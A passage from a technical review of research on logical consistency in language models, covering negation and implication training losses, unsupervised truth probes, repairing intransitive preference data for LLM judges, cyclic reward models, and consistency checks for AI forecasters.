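The negation-only model always followed the rule when it answered "yes" or "no" but never when it answered "right" or "wrong", so its average of 0.48 is not representative of any format. In the last two formats its factuality was 0.00, meaning it accepted practically no true statements.

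Even the perfect score probably reflects a shortcut. A model can satisfy the negation rule by accepting every plain statement and rejecting every one that contains "not", and this model's factuality was only 0.44 in the formats where it was consistent. Calanzone and colleagues also ran it on 2,635 plain statements from EntailmentBank, a set of science explanations. It answered "yes" 2,538 times, never answered "no", and gave neither answer the other 97 times. When the options were "true" and "false", it never answered "false", though most of its replies were invalid. The training apparently taught it to respond to the word "not" regardless of what the rest of the sentence claimed.

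The combined model stayed consistent when the answer words changed, which is the experiment's best evidence that it learned more than a pattern. It was less robust to other changes. When the prompt contained two worked examples instead of an instruction, negation consistency on the training entities was 0.57. On EntailmentBank, where every statement is true, the same model accepted 79% of the statements when answering yes/no and 33% when answering true/false, so it wrongly rejected hundreds of statements in the true/false format that it accepted in the yes/no format.

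That feature of EntailmentBank also makes its main scores hard to interpret. The implication-only model's answers were consistent with 98% of the inferences, but it gave almost no negative answers, and a model that always answers "yes" would score 100%. The combined model scored about 0.69 regardless of the number of chained inference steps. The untrained model scored 0.87 for one step and about 0.6 for three or more.

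In a further experiment, Llama-2-7B was trained on facts about six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, and tested on 432 narrower ones. Factuality rose from 0.21 to 0.72, but negation consistency rose only from 0.26 to 0.42, still lower than random guessing would score. The model learned to apply a category's properties to its members much better than it learned to handle negated statements about them.

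### Labels without a consistency loss

*Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models only to answer correctly, without a consistency loss, because a model that answers both a statement and its negation correctly is also consistent. The facts came from knowledge graphs, which store them as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Vietnam, capital, Hanoi". The prompt listed related triples and asked whether a given one was correct. The 4,000 training examples consisted of true facts, false facts, and pairs of facts joined by "and" or "or".

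Llama-2-7B's negation consistency on single facts rose from 0.76 to 0.94 on Freebase, the knowledge graph used for training, and from 0.44 to 0.88 on NELL, a graph absent from training. Averaged over three models, three graphs and all the main query types, consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.88 and accuracy from 0.69 to 0.88.

However, Ghosh and colleagues made these negations by swapping the object rather than adding "not", so the negation of the Hanoi fact names another place as Vietnam's capital. Two such statements can both be false, and a model can tell them apart without understanding negation, just by checking which triple is in the prompt. Without the list of triples, Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 0.51 and its consistency 0.03. Larger models hardly needed the training. An instruction to answer "yes" only if the fact was in the list raised Llama-2-70B's consistency from 0.53 to 0.99.

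A harder test used queries of the form "there exists an entity such that...", paired with their logical negations, which begin "for all entities". After training only on the simpler queries, Gemma-2B gave opposite answers to most of these pairs but was only slightly better at telling which statement was true. Its consistency rose from 0.00 to 0.80, and its accuracy from 0.50 to 0.57. These figures imply that it got both answers right in about 47% of pairs and both wrong in about 33%.

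Models can also learn a shortcut from ordinary labels. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". When models had answered the question correctly without the "not", they repeated that answer ("Madrid") in 37% to 71% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. The open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

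Fine-tuning Gemma 3-12B on examples of acceptable answers raised the share of changed answers from 46.9% to 86.5% on five datasets outside the training material, but the model now relied on a few stock replies. When the question excluded the model's most common reply, it changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, down from 34.2% before training. Yoon and colleagues also tried an objective that does not specify a replacement answer. It amplifies the shift that the word "not" already causes in the model's output, and does so more strongly when the original answer was more confident. This raised the share of changed answers on the five datasets to 85.0% while preserving most of the variety in the answers.

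Contrastive Consistency Tuning, a 2026 method, works on the model's internal representations instead of its answers. Yadla's *Enforcing Logical Invariance in Large Language Models via Symmetry Pair Training* uses five logical transformation rules to rewrite problems from the reasoning datasets FOLIO and ProofWriter into equivalent prompts with a different structure. Training combines cross-entropy on the correct answers with a penalty on the distance between the representations of equivalent prompts. For Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B, this cut the contradiction rate by 19 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning and preserved overall accuracy.

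This result is better controlled than most because it includes a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. The labels are again essential, because a model that represented every prompt identically would incur no distance penalty. But the figure does not separate the five rules used to build the pairs from other equivalences, so it is unclear whether the model learned logical equivalence in general.

### Many features satisfy a negation rule

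Gemma's opposite but often wrong answers are an instance of a general problem. Researchers first worked it out for a method that leaves the language model unchanged. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to recover a model's knowledge even when its output is false. They used its activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a text. For each yes/no question, they fed the model two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". They then trained a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability that the text is true.

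The probe had no labels. Its loss for a question was

$$\bigl[p^+ - (1-p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2,$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are its probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" texts. The first term is zero when the two sum to 1. The second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues argued that few features inside a language model besides truth would satisfy both conditions. Across five models, the probe's average accuracy was 71.2%, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The loss cannot tell which side of the probe means "true", so they scored both possibilities and kept the better one.

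*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a low loss does not show that a probe has found truth. A probe could instead track any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. It would output 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text if the property holds, and the reverse if it does not. The two outputs always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. A thousand questions allow 2<sup>1000</sup> such properties, all with the same loss as truth.

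The proof shows only that these probes can exist, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training finds them. They added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probe's accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance, and many training runs produced a probe that detected the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly assigned opinion from a character named Alice, and the probe tracked her opinion instead of the review's. A standard statistical method that ignores the consistency rule made similar predictions, which suggests that the rule contributed little to the original results.

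They expect further consistency rules to help only partly. Representing the beliefs of many people and groups helps a language model predict what they write, and each of those sets of beliefs could satisfy negation, implication and other rules about as well as the model's own.

### How far the objection applies to fine-tuning

By the same algebra, the LoCo negation loss is zero for any fine-tuned model that answers plain statements according to some yes/no property and gives the opposite answer to their negations. One of $p$ and $q$ is then 1 and the other is 0, so the sum inside the logarithm is 1. The simplest such rule is to answer "yes" to every statement without a "not" and "no" to its negation, and the negation-only model seems to have learned it.

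Fine-tuning has a different aim, though. A probe is supposed to reveal what a model already believes, so a probe that tracks Alice's opinion has failed. Fine-tuning is supposed to make the model's answers true and consistent with each other, and it starts from a model whose answers already carry a lot of information about the truth. The objection shows that a negation loss does not guarantee good answers, but training without labels could still produce them.

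*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches for a set of true/false labels in which the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others, then fine-tunes the model on those labels. Simple logical rules, such as "two different answers cannot both be true", are used only to block trivial solutions like giving every example the same label. On questions about common misconceptions and on checking solutions to maths problems, Llama 3 models trained this way matched models trained on correct labels.

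The same method did no better than chance when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. That preference is as consistent as any other, but nothing in the model favours it. Both the earlier success and this failure fit Farquhar and colleagues' explanation that training without labels finds whatever is most prominent in the model, which is often the truth for common misconceptions and school maths.

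Labelled facts address the objection more directly, because they rule out every property that conflicts with them. Answering "yes" to everything, for example, fails as soon as one statement is labelled false. But labels constrain only the statements they cover. The LoCo model trained only on implication had plenty of labelled facts and still ignored "not", while the model trained only on negation had no labelled facts to learn from. Only the combination gave answers that were mostly true and mostly reversed when the statement was negated. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for a similar combination, in which labels specify the task and a preference for answers that are coherent under the pretrained model guards against overfitting to those labels.

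Many properties can fit the same labelled facts. If every label in the training set matches both the truth and what most people would say, the labels cannot determine which of the two the model learns. Only tests on statements where the two differ can show which it learned, and BeliefBank's facts about birds and flowers were not designed for such tests. Farquhar and colleagues add that labels record what people know, which may differ from the knowledge encoded in the model, and that accurate labels become hard to obtain once that knowledge exceeds the labellers' own.

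## Training pairwise judges on data repaired into a ranking

The facts behind the LoCo experiments did not contradict one another, but human preference data can be inconsistent. Annotators who compare summaries or chatbot answers usually agree on only 60% to 80% of pairs, according to Liu and colleagues, so a dataset can easily contain labels that put A above B, B above C and C above A. Their method, REPAIR, turns such labels into a ranking before training. The training is ordinary fine-tuning on labelled comparisons, with no consistency loss.

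### Three scores and a judge that always picks the first item

Liu and colleagues score each judge on transitivity (the share of five-item sets without a cycle), order invariance, and negation consistency (naming different items when asked which is better and which is worse). A judge that answered by coin flip would score 11.7% on transitivity and 50% on the other two.

The transitivity score treats a set with one cycle the same as a set full of them. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use an older measure that separates the two, the coefficient of consistency that Kendall and Smith devised for human judges. It is

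$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}},$$

where $T$ is the number of three-item cycles and $T_{\max}$ the largest number possible. Five items can contain at most five such cycles, so a set with two of them gets 0.6. Under the score of Liu and colleagues it simply fails.

A bigger problem is the algorithm for building the graph of judgments, given in the paper's appendix. It puts the items in a fixed order and asks about each pair once, always listing the earlier item first. A judge that always picks the first-listed item would therefore score 100% on transitivity. The bias would show up in the other two scores, which would both be 0%.

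This probably inflates the transitivity of some untrained models. Llama-2-7B scored 88.3% for transitivity when comparing summaries, but its order invariance was only 57.5%, and it agreed with human annotators on 57.5% of pairs. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, transitivity on this task fell for all ten of them, and Llama-2-7B's score dropped to 42.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models apply different standards to different pairs when they reason this way.

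A fall like that does not necessarily mean worse judgment. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also reports more intransitivity with step-by-step reasoning, even though accuracy rose. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning made judges less sensitive to the order of the answers but also less transitive.

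Asking about each pair in both orders closes the loophole. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) did this with six judges on two collections of school texts, and counted a pair as tied if the verdict changed after the swap. The share of triples with a strict cycle rounded to 0.0% for every judge. Most of the remaining violations had the form "A ties with B, B ties with C, but A beats C", as one would expect from a judge that notices only large differences. Position does not explain every cycle, though. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles in which swapping the answers changed none of its three verdicts.

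### From noisy comparisons to a ranking

REPAIR starts by giving each item a win-loss rate:

$$w = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}.$$

It then ranks the items by this rate and writes out every comparison that the ranking implies.

Suppose annotators compare four summaries and prefer A to B, B to C, C to A, A to D, and B to D. Nobody compares C with D. The first three labels form a cycle.

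| Summary | Wins | Losses | Win-loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The ranking ties A and B for first, followed by C and then D. It implies five comparisons: A over C, B over C, A over D, B over D, and C over D. The method has reversed the label C over A, inferred C over D, which nobody had compared, and dropped the label A over B because it leaves tied items uncompared.

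The repaired data in the experiment score 100% on order invariance, so each pair presumably appears in both listing orders. That would turn the five comparisons into ten training questions, and adding "which is worse?" versions would make twenty.

Dropped labels are more common than one might assume from the example. If annotators compare every pair exactly once, any cycle produces at least one tie. Without ties, every item would have a different number of wins, from all possible wins down to none. The first item would then have beaten all the others, the second all but the first, and so on, so there could be no cycle. When three items form a cycle and have no other comparisons, all three have a rate of 0, and REPAIR writes out nothing.

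The method can also drop labels that don't contradict any others. Given A over B, B over C and C over D, it ties B with C, because each has one win and one loss. Liu and colleagues therefore tried two alternatives. Elo ratings use such chains of comparisons but depend on the order in which the comparisons arrive. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a score $\theta$ and sets the probability that A beats B to $\sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. This model also uses chains, but tends to give slightly different scores to items that should tie. The choice of method made little difference to the trained judges. Transitivity was 97.5% for judges trained on data repaired with win-loss rates, 97.7% with Elo and 98.6% with Bradley-Terry.

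### What the repaired data changed

The main experiment used human comparisons of summaries. These were already nearly free of cycles, with a transitivity of 98.4%, so Liu and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random, which lowered it to 87.6%. REPAIR expanded the 14,800 noisy comparisons to 30,900, and the negated versions doubled that to 61,800. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B separately on each of the three datasets and tested the resulting judges on 200 held-out examples. The scores, in per cent, were:

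| Training data | Human agreement | Transitivity | Order invariance | Negation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
| Noisy | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| Repaired | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| Repaired, with negations | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

Ordinary training on the noisy labels accounts for most of the improvement. It raised transitivity by 10.8 points and order invariance by 18.2. Repairing the data added another 3.5 points to transitivity and 2.8 to order invariance. The repair looks better when we count failures. The share of five-item sets with a cycle fell from 18.9% to 8.1% with noisy data and to 4.6% with repaired data, so the repair eliminated over two fifths of the remaining failures.

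Training on noisy labels worked so well because the noise was random. A summary contains no sign of whether the researchers flipped its label, so the model's best guess is still the original label, and training on thousands of examples averages out most of the flips. Contradictions that follow a pattern would be harder to average out. The experiment also lacks a judge trained on the original, unflipped labels, so there is no way to tell whether the repair does more than undo the researchers' own flips.

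The negation column is more informative about whether the judge uses a single underlying ranking. The repaired data contained no contradictions, and the judge trained on them was highly transitive. But on 39% of pairs, it chose the same summary when asked which was better and when asked which was worse, slightly more often than before any training. A judge that used one ranking for both questions should not do this unless it misinterpreted the word "worse".

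Negated training examples fixed most of the problem, but they used the same kind of question as the test. The experiment shows that the model can learn to answer "which is worse?", but not whether it would then handle "which one would you reject?". Liu and colleagues also didn't test the summary judge on another task. All the gains were on new texts that used the same wording as the training examples, which is the easiest kind of generalisation.

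They repeated the whole procedure on a second task, ranking web passages by their relevance to a search query. The labels came from rankings by GPT-3.5-turbo, so "human agreement" here means agreement with that model. The pattern was the same. Transitivity rose from 74.2% to 86.7% after training on the noisy data and to 91.3% after training on the repaired data. Negation consistency stayed between 62.9% and 64.7% until negated examples raised it to 85.5%.

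### More data or more consistent data

In the main experiment the repaired dataset was twice as large as the noisy one, and the version with negations four times as large. Liu and colleagues checked whether size explained the results by sampling the repaired data down to the size of the noisy data and training again:

| Training data, equal size | Human agreement | Transitivity | Order invariance | Negation consistency |
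|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 84.7 | 68.2 | 64.0 |
| Noisy | 71.3 | 92.4 | 79.6 | 60.9 |
| Repaired | 69.1 | 96.3 | 88.9 | 61.7 |
| Repaired, with negations | 68.8 | 96.2 | 86.2 | 84.5 |

Transitivity still improves by 3.9 points, so the gain does not come from the extra data. Human agreement drops by 2.2 points, which Liu and colleagues attribute to information lost in sampling.

The first two rows differ from those in the earlier table, although neither the data nor the method had changed. The order invariance of the judge trained on noisy data is 79.6% here and was 88.4% before. That difference is three times the gain from repair in the first table. In the second table, the gain is 9.3 points. Repaired data probably do improve order invariance, but the size of the improvement is unclear from these two runs. The runs also cannot separate the effect of the ranking from that of listing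 each pair in both orders. Adding swapped copies to the noisy data, with the contradictions left in, would have been a useful control.

### Filtering out a judge's own contradictions

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on naturally occurring contradictions. They had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare answers from 14 chatbots to the same questions, with each pair shown in both orders. Wherever its judgments formed a cycle, they ranked those answers by number of wins. They then deleted every judgment that disagreed with this ranking, about 20% of the data, and added no new ones. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the remaining data and tested it on answers from seven other chatbots.

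The measure is the share of answers that are part of a cycle, so lower is better. Averaged over five sets of questions, the untrained small model scored 81.5% and its teacher 68.0%. Training on the raw judgments lowered the small model's score to 59.9%, and training on the filtered judgments lowered it to 46.7%. Deleting a random 20% of the judgments instead gave 60.1%, so the improvement over raw data depended on which judgments were deleted. Filtered data also did better when the model was trained on one set of questions and tested on all five, averaging 50.5% compared with 64.3% for raw data.

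This is better evidence for repairing data than the experiment with random flips, because the filtered dataset was smaller than the raw one and the errors were the teacher's own. The evidence that the student became more transitive in the strict sense is weaker. Yu and colleagues count a changed verdict after a swap as a tie, so if A ties with B and B with C, but A beats C, all three answers count as non-transitive. The filter also removes order bias from the training data, since at most one of two opposite verdicts on the same pair can fit the ranking. A student that only learned to change its verdict less often after a swap would therefore score much better. Strict cycles were rare in Brocai and Becker's data, so this may account for most of the improvement.

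Agreement with human annotators hardly moved in this experiment either, rising from 66.5% to 67.1%.

### When the cycle is real

Both methods treat a cycle as a mistake, but pooled preferences can be cyclic even if no annotator has made a mistake. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. REPAIR would give all three answers a rate of 0 and discard the comparisons, losing the information that each pair had a majority winner.

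The usual reward models cannot represent a majority that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They follow the Bradley-Terry model, where A beats B only if A has the higher score. The score differences around this cycle, $(\theta_A - \theta_B) + (\theta_B - \theta_C) + (\theta_C - \theta_A)$, add up to zero, so they can't all be positive.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single score with a vector. In the simplest case each answer is an arrow in the plane, and the strength of the preference for answer $i$ over answer $j$ is

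$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j,$$

where $(a_i, b_i)$ are the coordinates of $i$. For arrows of length 1, this is the sine of the angle from $i$ to $j$, measured anticlockwise. If A, B and C point to 0°, 120° and 240°, each is 120° ahead of the one before it, and the strength is sin 120° ≈ 0.87 every time. Applying $\sigma$ turns this into a probability of about 70% for A over B, B over C and C over A. Setting every $b$ to the same positive constant gives back the Bradley-Terry model, with $a$ as the score. Longer vectors can represent any pattern of preferences.

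On four datasets built to contain cycles, this general preference model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while a scalar reward model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. No ranking could have done much better, because a ranking can satisfy at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. Zhang and colleagues constructed the cycles from a dataset that rates each answer separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, so the result shows that the model can represent cycles but does not show how common they are among people.

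Evidence from ordinary preference data is mixed. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the general preference model built on Gemma-2B averaged 82.3% and the scalar model 74.9%. With a larger base model, the general model's lead shrank to 1.3 points. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the newer RewardBench 2, where the general model was slightly ahead in one of four configurations and slightly behind in the other three.

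Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of preference model to train a chatbot. After three rounds of training with the 2B versions, the chatbot beat GPT-4-turbo's answers 45.6% of the time with the general model and 42.1% with the scalar one. Its answers had also become longer, and judges tend to favor longer answers. After a correction for length, the scalar model did better, with a win rate of 40.0% against 36.1% for the general model.

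Huang and colleagues see a structural weakness in the vector approach. Take the three arrows again and add an answer that everybody prefers to all of them. Its arrow would need A, B and C within the half-turn that follows it, but a cycle requires them to be spread around the whole circle. More dimensions help, although for any fixed number some cycle leaves no room for a clear winner. Their hybrid model therefore adds the two kinds of preference together:

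$$s(i \succ j) = (r_i - r_j) + \text{cyclic part}(i, j).$$

The scalar reward $r$ can rank one answer above all the answers in a cycle of any complexity, while the vectors represent the cycle. On artificial data with a cycle and a clear winner, the hybrid learned faster and became more accurate than the general model. On RewardBench 2, it beat the best of the other models by 1.2 points with the smaller base model and 0.9 with the larger.

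Training the hybrid on human data would not reliably show how cyclic the preferences are, because the model does not cleanly separate the ordinary ranking from the cyclic part. The second part is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero, and Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51) in a trained model. The cyclic part therefore probably included some of the ordinary ranking.

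The objection is sound in principle, but nobody in this literature has shown that forcing a ranking discards much information in practice. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* accepts that human preferences can be intransitive but still treats transitivity as desirable in a judge, partly because no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences exists. The summary comparisons that Liu and colleagues started from contained hardly any cycles, though there were only about six comparisons per text, which left little opportunity for cycles to appear. Most of the cycles in their experiment were certainly errors, because the researchers had added them deliberately.

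### Uses that need an order

But many users of a judge want a sorted list. A search engine has to put some result first, and a cycle of judgments doesn't determine which. Liu and colleagues tested this use with PairS, which runs merge sort with a language model making the comparisons that transitivity doesn't already settle.

On the web passages, the correlation between the sorted list and the reference ranking was 0.19 for the untrained judge, 0.58 after training on noisy data and 0.61 after training on repaired data. As before, the repair helped, but most of the improvement came from training on the noisy data.

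Their comparison of untrained models is less convincing. Phi-3-mini was more transitive than GPT-3.5-turbo (92.8% against 82.5%) and ranked summaries slightly better, despite agreeing with humans slightly less often. But their rankings' correlations with human ratings were practically the same, at 0.339 and 0.335. Mistral-7B was more transitive than either, yet its ranking had the lowest correlation of the five models tested (0.277). Mistral-7B also had low order invariance, so much of its transitivity may have come from the way the pairs were listed.

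Transitivity does not guarantee a stable order either. Pokharel and colleagues describe a method that shuffles the items at random and answers every question from the resulting list, which would be perfectly transitive but give a different ranking on every run. They found a milder mismatch between transitivity and stability when three small open models ranked people for housing support and emergency care. Llama-3-8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen2.5-7B had the most cycles on three of them, but its rankings were the most stable on all four when they repeated the process with a new sample of pairs.

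Brocai and Becker explain why cycles can matter little. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reversed judgment between two nearly equal items is almost as likely as the correct one. Most inconsistencies are of this kind, and they barely change the final ranking, whereas a reversal between a very good and a very bad item damages it. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, the rate of intransitivity had only a moderate correlation with ranking accuracy (−0.61, not statistically significant), while order invariance on the quarter of pairs that were furthest apart had a correlation of 0.90 with it. On pairs of school texts, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict after the two texts were swapped only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet its ranking matched the teachers' about as well.

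A ranking also doesn't require a transitive judge if it is practical to compare every pair. AlpacaEval, a popular leaderboard for chatbots, ranks them by how often they beat one fixed model. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models in turn as the fixed model, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. They then had the judge compare all the models with one another and fitted Bradley-Terry scores. This raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.950 to 0.964, with no change to the judge. The scores always give an order, even when the judgments contain cycles. Merge sort has no such safeguard, because it never makes the comparisons that would reveal a cycle.

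## Forecasters tested on ten probability rules

A judge that picks the better of two summaries can contradict itself in only a few ways. A forecaster's probabilities should satisfy many rules of probability theory, so a researcher can enforce one rule and use the others as held-out tests. Forecasting also needs such tests because they let researchers check a forecast about 2028 against the forecaster's other answers today, without waiting for the outcome.

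### Ten rules for separate answers

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) defines ten such checks. In the table, $F(A)$ is the probability the forecaster gives to event A, and $F(B \mid A)$ is the probability it gives when asked about B assuming A happens.

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | $F(A) + F(\text{not } A) = 1$ |
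| Paraphrase | $F(A) = F(B)$ if A and B mean the same |
| Consequence | $F(A) \le F(B)$ if A implies B |
| Conjunction | $\max(F(A)+F(B)-1,\,0) \le F(A \text{ and } B) \le \min(F(A), F(B))$ |
| Disjunction | $\max(F(A), F(B)) \le F(A \text{ or } B) \le \min(1,\, F(A)+F(B))$ |
| And-or | $F(A)+F(B) = F(A \text{ and } B) + F(A \text{ or } B)$ |
| But | $F(A \text{ or } B) = F(A) + F(B \text{ but not } A)$ |
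| Conditional | $F(A)\,F(B \mid A) = F(A \text{ and } B)$ |
| Chained conditional | $F(A)\,F(B \mid A)\,F(C \mid A \text{ and } B) = F(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C)$ |
| Expected evidence | $F(A) = F(A \mid B)\,F(B) + F(A \mid \text{not } B)\,(1-F(B))$ |

If a forecaster gives a party a 0.7 probability of winning an election and gives strong economic growth the year after a probability of 0.6, its probability for both must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. If it also gives growth a probability of 0.5 given that the party wins, the conditional rule requires the probability of both to be 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The expected evidence rule requires the forecast for A to equal the average of the forecasts for A if B happens and if B doesn't, weighted by the probability of each case.

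Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and another 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. GPT-4o combined the questions into sets that fit each rule, and a filter removed pairs with no sensible connection. Each forecaster was tested on 500 sets per rule and answered every question in a separate query. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini broke the negation rule on 58% of the sets from the forecasting sites, not counting small discrepancies.

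### Putting a price on a contradiction

Paleka and colleagues compare violations of different rules by measuring them all in money, as de Finetti did. A bookmaker who never changes the price can lose any amount to a bettor who keeps betting, so the linear program mentioned earlier divides the profit by the stake. Their arbitrage metric instead assumes a market maker whose prices move with each trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from $p_0$ to $p$ earns $\ln(p/p_0)$ if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$ if it does not. One of these is negative, so a trade on a single question can always lose money. When several forecasts contradict one another, the trader can move all the prices at once so that the total is positive whatever happens, and the size of the violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee this way.

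Suppose the forecaster gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The trader moves the prices to $p$ and $1-p$. If the event happens, the trader earns $\ln(p/0.5)$ on the first question and $\ln(p/0.4)$ on the second, because the price of "no" on the negated question was 0.4. If it does not happen, the two amounts are $\ln\frac{1-p}{0.5}$ and $\ln\frac{1-p}{0.6}$. The guaranteed profit is largest where the two totals are equal, at

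$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.6}} \approx 0.816,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.45$. The profit is then $\ln(0.45^2/0.2)$, or about 0.01 with the unrounded $p$. The same steps give the general formula for negation:

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{F(A)\,(1-F(\text{not }A))} + \sqrt{(1-F(A))\,F(\text{not }A)}\right).$$

Paleka and colleagues count a set as a failure when its violation is at least 0.01, which is where this example sits.

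The logarithm makes the metric stricter near certainty. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 have a sum that is off from 1 by 0.1, as do forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, but the second pair's violation is 0.057, more than five times as large as the first's. That seems right, since someone would bet very differently on an event given a probability of 0.01 than on one given 0.11.

A second measure, the frequentist metric, compares the discrepancy with sampling noise. It imagines a forecaster that simulates the world 400 times and reports how often each event occurred. Such a forecaster would rarely be perfectly coherent, so the metric divides the observed gap by the size of gap one would expect from it. For negation this is

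$$\frac{|F(A)+F(\text{not }A)-1|}{\sqrt{F(A)(1-F(A)) + F(\text{not }A)(1-F(\text{not }A)) + 0.001}},$$

and a set fails above 0.129. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128 and just pass.

### Consistency and accuracy across models

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and a few other models, some with step-by-step reasoning. Forecasters with smaller violations tended to have better Brier scores. Averaged over the ten checks, the correlation between arbitrage violation and Brier score was 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions from news articles. With the frequentist metric, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.66.

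The conditional rule predicted accuracy best, with arbitrage correlations of 0.92 on the first set of questions and 0.71 on the second. Negation predicted it much less well, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. On the second set, the models that handled negation better were, if anything, slightly worse forecasters.

These figures describe differences between models, and models differ in many ways at once. A larger or better-trained model knows more about elections and is also better at reading a question that contains "not" or "given that", so it will score well on both measures even if neither affects the other. General ability does predict accuracy here: error rates on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. The sample is also small, and it leaves out forecasters that did worse than answering 0.5 to everything. (Including them would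 have helped the case for a correlation, as Paleka and colleagues point out.)

To find out whether consistency itself helps, one has to make a given forecaster more consistent and see what happens to its accuracy.

### Correcting forecasts without touching the weights

Paleka and colleagues did this with a procedure they call ArbitrageForecaster. Calculating the trader's best profit also yields the trader's prices, and those prices are coherent. The procedure returns them in place of the original forecasts. To answer question A under a given rule, it

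1. asks the base model for the probability of A;
2. has a language model write the related questions that the rule needs, such as the negation of A;
3. asks the base model about each of those separately;
4. computes the coherent prices that give the trader the largest guaranteed profit;
5. returns the new price for A and discards the others.

When there are several rules, it applies them one at a time. It gives the running forecast for A more weight each time, because that forecast already contains information from the earlier questions.

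This procedure doesn't guarantee that the forecaster is consistent, even on the rule it uses. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. The procedure corrects the first forecast to about 0.55 by comparing it with the second, and the second to about 0.65 by comparing it with the third. The gap between the first two is still 0.1. It helps to nest the procedure, using the corrected forecaster as the base model for another round of correction. If the forecasts converge as the nesting gets deeper, the violations shrink to zero.

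Nesting is expensive, though. Using all ten rules takes 49 model calls per question, or $49^r$ when the procedure is nested $r$ deep. With the cheap model GPT-4o-mini, Paleka and colleagues estimate a cost of about 2 cents per question at depth one and $2,500 at depth four. They therefore tested only negation, paraphrase, the two together, and expected evidence. Nesting expected evidence would create questions conditional on conditionals, so they instead repeated it up to four times, with a new related question each time.

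The table shows the average arbitrage violation (lower is better) on the news questions for GPT-4o-mini alone and after four rounds of each correction.

| Check | No correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Consequence | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
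| Conjunction | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Disjunction | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| And-or | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Chained conditional | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| All ten | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
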